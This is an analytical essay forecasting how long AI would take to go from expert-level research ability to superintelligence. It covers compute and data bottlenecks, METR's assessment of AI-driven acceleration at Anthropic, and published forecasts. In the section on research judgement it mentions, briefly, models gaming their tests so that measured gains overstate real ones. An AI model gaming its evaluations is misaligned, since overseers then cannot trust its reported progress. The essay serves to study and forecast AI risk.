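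If progress is steady, whether AI goes from expert level to ASI within 2.5 years depends on the distance between them. It does so only if it gains more than about 2.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, which is nearly twice what Greenblatt expects. If progress slows down as ideas run out, takeoff lasts longer than 2.5 years in every row, but a three-year takeoff would call for very different plans than one lasting a century.

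Takeoff can therefore be fast even if ASI is far above expert level, as long as returns to research are high enough. But the equation also assumes that software can keep improving for as long as necessary. Better software may never be able to produce a gain of 4.6 million times on the same chips, in which case AI companies would have to wait for more chips to cover the rest of the distance.

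## What could stretch takeoff beyond 2.5 years?

If automation triples the pace of research, and progress then accelerates as the central estimates suggest, software efficiency grows a thousandfold in about nine months. That calculation counts only researchers, but research also needs chips for experiments, data and time for training models, and a way to tell whether results are good. A company with a million AI researchers could still run short of any of these.

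### Computing power for experiments

If a company doubles its research staff but buys no more chips, it has twice as many ideas to test on the same machines. The extra researchers might make up for the shortage of machines by designing experiments more carefully, running them at a smaller scale or dropping the ones least likely to work. They might instead just lengthen the wait for machines.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company will want more computing per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace research effort, the E of the growth equation, with a mixture of computing power K and research labour L:

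E = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. If σ is above 1, the exponent on L is positive, so the labour term and research effort both grow without limit as AI researchers multiply. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as researchers multiply, and research effort approaches a ceiling that depends only on K.

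The table shows how much faster research would go if the staff grew and the chips stayed the same. This illustration gives computing and labour equal weight and sets λ to 1.

| σ | Pace with 1,000 times the staff | Pace with unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | No limit |

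A σ of 0.8 still allows one large jump, but ideas keep getting harder to find afterwards. With β at 1.01 and software starting from its recent pace, the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes about ten months, the second seven years and the third about sixty. With σ below 1, progress could explode only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then have caused explosive progress without any AI.

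Even a σ of exactly 1 may not be enough. Extra researchers then count only for labour's share of the effort, so λ × (1−γ) has to exceed β. With the central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, computing's weight, γ, has to be below 28%. Ho and Whitfill gave it a weight of about two-thirds when they estimated OpenAI's research effort.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers, computing prices and computing use for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations. When they used raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace computing. When they instead counted experiments near the scale of the largest models, dividing the computing available for research by the amount needed to train a frontier model, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically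 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The results differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing throughout. If something's share of spending rises as it gets cheaper, people are substituting it for the alternative. If its share rises as it gets more expensive, they can't easily do without it.

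Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of frontier-scale experiments, which is the quantity the second fit is about. In the first fit, σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold.

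Read literally, the near-zero estimate implies that AI researchers would not speed up progress, but also that progress would continue at today's pace instead of fading. If the number of experiments never grew and extra staff were useless without them, research effort stayed flat for a decade. Software still improved steadily, which is possible in the growth equation only if ideas were not getting harder to find.

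The main way around the limit is to learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but AI researchers might keep getting better at extrapolating. GovAI notes that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and calls the evidence on computing power mixed. It adds that progress may be slower on a fixed supply of chips, because past software improvements came in years when computing power was growing fast. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones with little.

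### Training time and data

A frontier training run can take three months or more, which limits how often a new generation of AI researchers can start work. Ord showed that this delay rules out infinite growth, but it adds little to the time a large finite gain takes, because each generation is so much more productive than the one before. In the worked example, where automation initially triples the pace, a thousandfold gain takes 1.1 years with generations six months apart and 1.3 years with generations a year apart.

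Companies may also be able to shorten the wait. They can repeatedly improve an existing model with further training and better tools, and more efficient training lets them reach a given level of ability sooner. But they might use the efficiency gains to train bigger models instead, and then the runs would take just as long. GovAI found no direct evidence on how much training time would hold back progress, and considers it unclear how far these workarounds can go.

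Data could be a more serious problem in some fields. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for an AI that is already better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by training models on their own successful attempts at problems whose answers can be checked automatically. AI research is fairly well suited to this method, because an AI can change a training program, run it and measure the result.

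Biology is less suited to rapid AI progress because experiments on living things take time. If each takes six months, only five rounds fit into 2.5 years, and the fifth round's results arrive only at the end. More experiments can run in parallel, but a round that builds on earlier results has to wait for them. An AI might therefore become vastly superhuman at mathematics, programming and AI research years before it reached that level in medicine, and the lagging fields would delay ASI.

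### Tasks that resist automation

If AI made 90% of research instantaneous and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster. GovAI judges that these remaining tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough. It relies on a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues that includes both software and hardware. GovAI acknowledges that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow everything else down.

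The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects bottlenecks to slow takeoff a lot. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes more or less all the code on many teams. These teams release software moderately faster, but output hasn't exploded as many people expected, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He predicts that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and reaches similar ideas.

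This is a good reason to doubt that today's automation will soon lead to an intelligence explosion, but a weaker reason to expect a long takeoff once AI reaches expert level. An AI that still needs people to do essential thinking is not yet a TED-AI, so most of this delay would come before takeoff starts. Narayanan's worry about similar ideas does apply during takeoff, since a million copies of one model may explore fewer directions than a million different people would.

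### Judgement that is hard to score

Choosing what to research is one of the hardest tasks to automate. Ron Bodkin built a model around it in *AI Takeoff* (2026), with help from Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In the model, researchers test ideas at small scale, run the best one at full scale, and hope the result is valuable outside the laboratory. An idea can fall short at either of the last two steps. "Transfer" is the share of the small-scale gain that survives at full scale, and "validity" is how well the measured gain reflects what the researchers wanted.

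Suppose a team tests a hundred changes to its training method on small models and picks the one that raises a coding score by ten points. If the full-sized model gains only five points, transfer was poor. If it gains all ten but has mostly learned to satisfy the tests, validity was poor. The team can measure transfer as soon as the large run finishes, so AI can practise predicting it. Validity may not become clear until people have used the model for months, and it is even harder to judge when the model games its tests.

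Bodkin adapted a model published eight days earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In both models, AI's judgement about transfer improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin assumes that its judgement about validity improves by only 0.5, a rate nobody has measured, and TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. If judgement about validity also improves by 3, TED-AI arrives 20 months earlier, in June 2027.

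The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that AI research is so hard to judge. In an essay quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he compares it to mathematics, where AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that both fields have answers that AI can check and plenty of room for combining ideas from neighbouring areas. GovAI adds that in some situations AI is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But researchers can check those predictions by running the experiments, so this is better evidence about transfer than about validity. Bodkin's distinction still holds, although his figure of 0.5 could easily be too low.

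Bodkin also cites the writer Tom Reed, who thinks that in most fields other than coding, the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, slow adoption by ordinary organisations would slow the growth of AI's abilities as well as its effects on the economy.

In Bodkin's model, what he calls the takeoff lasts only about a year and a half because the gains compound, so slow progress on validity delays expert-level AI without making the later stage especially long. Slow progress could still matter more if the endpoint is demanding. If an ASI needs judgement 8 standard deviations beyond the best human's, getting there at the 2025 pace of research takes 2.7 years when AI gains 3 standard deviations a year, but 16 years when it gains 0.5. With research running at ten times the 2025 pace, those times fall to about three months and 19 months.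 At five times the pace, the slower case takes more than three years.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Several sceptics accept that AI is improving AI but deny that this leads to a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expected a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff. The futurist Ramez Naam makes the most detailed case. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away.

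Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, reduces it to four arguments: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process; each increase in AI's ability speeds up research by less than the last; keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power; and in September 2026 there was no sign that progress was accelerating. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data might change his conclusions.

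Later evidence has weakened the last of these arguments most. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely, agree that progress has sped up. But they find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, which supports Naam's point about resources.

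Naam was not persuaded by METR's report, because Anthropic had removed the most compelling evidence from the published version. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. These are fair reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect, but weaker reasons to think there was no effect at all.

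Naam's first argument has held up better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a November follow-up, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside AI companies. For 1 September, the extrapolation gave tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about twelve minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If AI struggles this much with ordinary research work, TED-AI may be further away than the benchmarks suggest.

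That would postpone takeoff but not necessarily lengthen it. Naam's "five to ten times" comes from data gathered while people still do or direct much of the research. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises total research effort by only 1%, because people still do the rest. Once AI does all the research, the same improvement raises effort by 10%, so automation alone makes the loop ten times stronger. GovAI agrees with Naam that the gains so far are too small to trigger an explosion, but thinks newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

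Naam also doubts, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), that large numbers of agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains. If he is right, λ in the growth equation is low, which would lengthen takeoff even after full automation. With β at 1.01, progress accelerates only if λ is above 1.01, which is more than Jones's theory allows. Naam's doubts about parallel work therefore count more against a fast takeoff than his estimate of today's loop does.

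### How much time each limit could add

The table ranks the limits by how much time each could add to a takeoff that would otherwise take about nine months. The figures are rough calculations from the examples above, for cases where each limit has a strong effect.

| Limit | Time it could add | Assumption behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | 1.5 to 6.5 years | AI researchers bring no speed-up at all |
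| Data from the physical world | Possibly several years, in some fields | Each round of learning waits for slow experiments |
| Judgement that is hard to score | 1.3 to 2.7 years | It improves at Bodkin's slower rate while research runs at five to ten times the 2025 pace |
| Training time | 4 to 7 months | Generations are six months to a year apart |
| Tasks that resist automation | Little | AI must master most of them before takeoff starts |

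The figure for computing power allows for a growing supply of chips. In Bodkin's model, computing power grows by about 180% a year. If that continues and software keeps improving at its recent pace, effective compute grows a thousandfold in 3.2 years, even if AI researchers add nothing to that pace. A hundredfold gain, which is enough for ASI on the most optimistic estimate, takes 2.2 years. Greenblatt's estimate for general ability implies that ASI needs a gain of 4.6 million times, which takes 7.2 years. So a severe shortage of computing power would probably push takeoff past 2.5 years, unless ASI is close to expert level.

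Data ranks second because it could cause delays as long as these, but only in fields where AI has to wait for the physical world. Steeply diminishing returns to research could add a longer delay than anything in the table. If ε is −0.3, a thousandfold gain takes seven years even after automation has tripled the pace. It is unclear how likely these delays are. In a July note that Whitfill helped write, METR (2026) examined possible bottlenecks and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

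The delays would also overlap. A company can collect data while it waits for chips, and train its next model while it waits for a laboratory result, so a takeoff slowed by all five limits would be much shorter than the five delays added together.

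## What do measurements show about AI speeding up AI research?

The worked examples so far assume that automation triples the pace of research at the start. Until late 2026, outsiders could do little to check such a number, because companies used their strongest AI models internally before anyone else could use them. The best-known evidence was Anthropic's report in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. But a company can write more code without building better models any sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on a more direct measure, the abilities of the models themselves.

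### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each model by the day it became available to most employees, even if the public never got to use it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

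Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, but outsiders can't check how the evidence led to them.

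METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. These are reasons to want a second assessment by another group, but they don't point to an error in any particular direction.

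### Scores rising 1.9 times as fast

METR's main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to put AI models on a single scale. One benchmark can't do this for long, because old models all score near zero on a hard test and new ones all score near 100% on an easy test. The index therefore combines many benchmarks, using a statistical procedure to find the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model that best fit all the scores. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took tests in common with both.

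METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence they couldn't publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

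When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 instead of 1.9. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference, though METR did not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was and 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poorer guide to ability and 1.4 the less trustworthy figure.

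The unreleased models strengthen the case that the change is lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its more capable Mythos line, with the same pace before and after. The newer internal models make that hard to believe, and adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

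A deeper doubt is whether each point on the index stands for the same amount of ability, as each degree Celsius stands for the same difference in temperature. If it doesn't, the finding that scores rise 1.9 times as fast means little. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. If points near the top of the index are easier to gain than points lower down, scores will rise faster even if progress hasn't sped up. They might equally be harder to gain, in which case the true acceleration is larger than the measured one. The problem is worse when models get nearly everything right on many of the tests, as they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks.

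### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress might speed up for reasons other than AI, such as more chips, better staff or a lucky discovery. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR thought other causes unrelated to AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

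The interviews that Brinsa describes give mixed evidence. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. The result is similar if the causes multiply instead of adding, because 1.9 to the power of 0.8 is also about 1.7.

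This factor of 1.7 is uncertain because both numbers behind it are. With an 80% share, the factor would be only 1.3 if we started from the 1.4 for all developers, and 2.5 if we started from 2.9. If AI caused half of the acceleration on Anthropic's index, the factor would be 1.45. Even so, 1.7 is well above what some close observers expected. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

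### How much faster the researchers must be working

AI progress depends on chips as well as researchers, so if AI makes every researcher 1.7 times as productive, progress speeds up by less than 1.7 times. For AI to speed up progress 1.7 times, it would have to make researchers more than 1.7 times as productive.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labour would have to speed up to double the pace of overall AI progress. Faster research speeds up only software, not the growth of computing power for training, so software has to improve at more than twice the old rate, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. This implies that software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of progress. If chips for experiments matter as much as labour, and their supply grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up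 in software. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration itself, Cotra estimates that labour would have to speed up by a factor of about four to nine.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses a simpler rule that he credits to Greenblatt. Under this rule, overall progress rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55, with no separate step for training compute. The table applies both methods to the two sizes of acceleration.

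| Method | Researchers' speed-up needed for 1.7 times the progress | Needed for 2 times |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's rule, as Kwa uses it | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Cotra's steps, if software supplies two-thirds of progress | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Cotra's steps, if software supplies half | 5.8 | 9 |

These are the speed-ups needed at the start. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. For this reason Cotra suggests that doubling the pace may now take about a tenfold speed-up, though she calls the number very uncertain. That would be like giving each researcher ten days of working time per calendar day, which would achieve more than having ten times as many staff.

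Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

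Kwa instead started from the eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with that, their total output in a standard economic model rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. But AI may write wordier code than people do, and researchers may ask for programs that were not worth writing before. Kwa settled on a factor of about 2.5.

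Under Greenblatt's rule, a speed-up of 2.5 makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure from METR's assessment. This agreement is encouraging because one estimate starts from code and the other from benchmark scores, but it isn't strong evidence. Kwa was writing about the spring of 2026, and under Cotra's steps the same speed-up makes progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

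Narayanan objects to this kind of inference altogether. He argues that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that automating them does not guarantee faster progress. People notice at once when they get more done, but they can tell whether a field has advanced only in retrospect. His objection weakens the evidence from polls and code counts more than the evidence from capability index scores, which rise only if the models get better at something.

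### A second measure, and why measuring is getting harder

METR also tracks time horizons for public models from several companies. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

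In its original data, METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Going from seven months to 3.6 means growing 1.9 times as fast, the same acceleration as on Anthropic's index. The match is partly coincidence, because the seven-month figure is an average over six years, METR had already suspected faster growth in 2024, and it has changed its set of tasks since. We also can't determine the cause from time horizons, since companies were also spending more on chips. But the time horizons make it less likely that the acceleration at Anthropic is purely a product of its own index.

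Both measures are becoming less reliable as models improve. To find a time horizon, METR needs to know how long each task takes a skilled person, and paying people to spend days on a task is slow and expensive. In the January 2026 version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so we can learn little from those comparisons about how much better the next model is. Models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, but it is difficult to say by how much.

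High benchmark scores can also exaggerate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real tasks inside AI companies raises the same doubt.

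### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, has a threshold for “dramatically accelerated progress due to AI”. Anthropic (2026) made the definition clearer in April after readers noted that the wording could be improved. As Cotra summarises the July version, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
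- The automation of AI research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Over 2026, Anthropic reported getting steadily closer to the threshold, a doubling of research speed. In April it said AI's effect was “well short of” a doubling. In August it said publicly that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had less confidence in this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it “may imminently meet” the threshold.

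Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The estimates are close enough to a doubling that the policy's wording matters. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the past, and METR allows that Anthropic may have been going through a slow stretch before late 2025, in which case 1.9 is too high. A strict reader might also want AI alone to account for the whole doubling, and a factor of 1.7 falls short of that. But Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, and with the speedup at 1.9 and AI still taking over more of the research, it has little reason to expect the speedup to stop there. Anthropic has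 probably met its threshold, or soon will.

### What this implies for the length of takeoff

People still direct the research that METR measured. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. By the time takeoff begins, AI will probably be speeding up research by more than 1.7 times, unless a shortage of chips for experiments limits the speedup.

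METR's figures also don't show whether progress feeds on itself. The 1.9 compares the average pace in two periods, so it could come from a single lasting jump in late 2025 or from a pace that is still climbing. The difference greatly affects how long takeoff would take. Cotra's steps imply that for overall progress to run 1.7 times as fast, software must be improving about 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast as before. If software kept that pace throughout takeoff, the thousandfold gain in the worked example would take 2.6 to 3.1 years, slightly too long to count as fast. It would take about a year if ε were 0.39 and nine or ten years if ε were −0.3.

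METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This finding supports the view that the pace will keep rising, and several forecasters have shortened their forecasts partly because of it. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, and the finding covers only a year, which is short compared with the wait for new chip factories.

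The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it is also a poor guide to the judgement an ASI would need, which improves much more slowly in Bodkin's pessimistic case. Nobody has published an equally deep assessment of OpenAI or Google, so the figure of 1.4 for all developers is the best available hint of how typical Anthropic's experience is.

A repeat of the assessment in late 2027 would be more informative than the first. If AI is doing much more of the research by then but Anthropic's pace is still about twice the old one, limited chips or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas are probably offsetting the extra effort. If the pace has risen to three or four times the old one without faster growth in computing power, the case for a takeoff in under 2.5 years will be much stronger.

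## What do forecasters predict, and how much of it falls under 2.5 years?

Hardly anyone has published a forecast specifically for the time from TED-AI to ASI. Most forecasters give either an arrival date or the length of a longer period that begins when AI takes over coding. To compare these forecasts, we have to convert them to the same interval, and the conversions are rough.

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might go from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Ten months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that the measurable parts were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

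In the table, "est." marks every figure calculated from what the forecaster published.

| Forecast | Stretch measured | Median length | Chance of under 2.5 years | TED-AI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, early 2010s | Human-level AI to superintelligence | 12 years (est.) | 13% (est.) | About 12 years (est.) |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI to superintelligence | Under 1 year | Not published | Under 1 year (est.) |
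| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder to ASI | About 1 year | Not published | 5 months (est.) |
| Lifland's simulations, December 2025 | AC to ASI | 4.5 years (est.) | 40% (est.) | 2.3 years, with a 52% chance of under 2.5 (est.) |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | AC to ASI | 2.1 years (est.) | 55% (est.) | 1 year, with a 73% chance of under 2.5 (est.) |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Full coding automation to superintelligence | 1.5 years (est.) | Not published | 7 months (est.) |
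| Cotra's naive extrapolation, November 2026 | November 2026 to superintelligence | Under 1 year | Not published | Under 1 year (est.) |

Lifland's rows are the most useful because he gave probabilities for a length of time. In December 2025 he put the chance of getting from AC to ASI within one year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. Fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to those two points gives a 55% chance that it takes less than 2.5 years. The chance for TED-AI to ASI must be at least as high, because TED-AI comes later than AC. It rises to 73% if TED-AI arrives halfway between AC and ASI, which is the assumption used in the last column.

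The survey row uses the same kind of curve. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Those experts answered before large language models existed, and the survey's definition of human-level AI only required matching a typical person in most professions.

Davidson's 2023 figures are also mainly of historical interest now. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in less than a year, 50% in less than three years and 80% in less than ten. He allowed only one more year for superintelligence because companies would by then have an enormous supply of AI labour for research. With the settings he chose, his model put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that the updated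 model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Dividing human time by a speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast takes the time people would need for each stretch without AI and divides it by how much AI would speed up the work.

They gave a 15% chance that no time would pass between the first superhuman coder and the first superhuman AI researcher, because the coder might already be good enough at research. Otherwise they guessed that people would need about four years to get from one to the other. They thought a superhuman coder would write code perhaps 100 times faster but make software progress only 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. By the time the superhuman AI researcher arrived, software progress would be 25 times as fast.

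Four years of work takes nearly ten months at 5 times the speed and about two months at 25 times. In their simulation, the speed-up rises gradually, and the median time is 0.3 years, or about four months. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a combined estimate of 0.55 years for the same stretch.

Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the later stretches the same way, using the 19 and 95 years of human work discussed earlier. The speed-ups are guesses, but even if every one were half as large, the 13 months from superhuman coder to ASI would become 26 months, still within 2.5 years. The human-only times are a bigger weakness because they are far less certain.

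### Simulating coding, research taste and chips together

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress from the present onwards in three stages. In the first stage, AI gradually takes over coding. In the second, AI's research taste rises to the level of the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research, and the simulation continues until AI approaches the limits of intelligence. The model assumes that companies keep adding chips throughout, whereas the 2025 forecast held computing power fixed. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

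The length of takeoff depends mainly on research taste. Once AI has fully automated coding, better coding adds little because experiments still have to wait for chips, while better taste lets AI get more out of each experiment. But ideas get harder to find, so the forecasters ask whether, if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes more or less time than the one before.

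In the 2025 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. With Lifland's median settings for the new model, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes three months and ASI is six doublings away, which is close to the rise from 25 to 2,000 in the older forecast, the six doublings take nine months at 0.7 and 30 months at 1.2. The extra chips would bring the 30 months, which is the 2.5-year cut-off for a fast takeoff, down somewhat.

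The doublings got shorter in 38% of Lifland's simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in the 2025 forecast. The outcomes ranged from a takeoff of a few months to an explosion that stalled until companies could add more chips.

The simulations gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised the three-year figure to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's improvements to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought that companies with a vast supply of AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer chips. Both adjustments are sensible, but they are judgements, and the forecast depends heavily on them. Without them, the chance of getting from TED-AI to ASI within 2.5 years is about even.

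Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, made even rougher adjustments in August 2026 to the stretch from AC to TED-AI. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he randomly assigned each simulated stretch a cap of two, five or ten years, or no cap, to allow for AI improving hardware. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case research involves delays that nobody has thought to model.

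### Dates have moved more than lengths

The AI Futures forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly, in both directions. The table gives their median dates for when AI takes over coding, except where it lists another milestone.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
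| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 |

The title *AI 2027* is misleading because 2027 was its authors' most likely single year, while their medians were later, as they explained in a note added afterward. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

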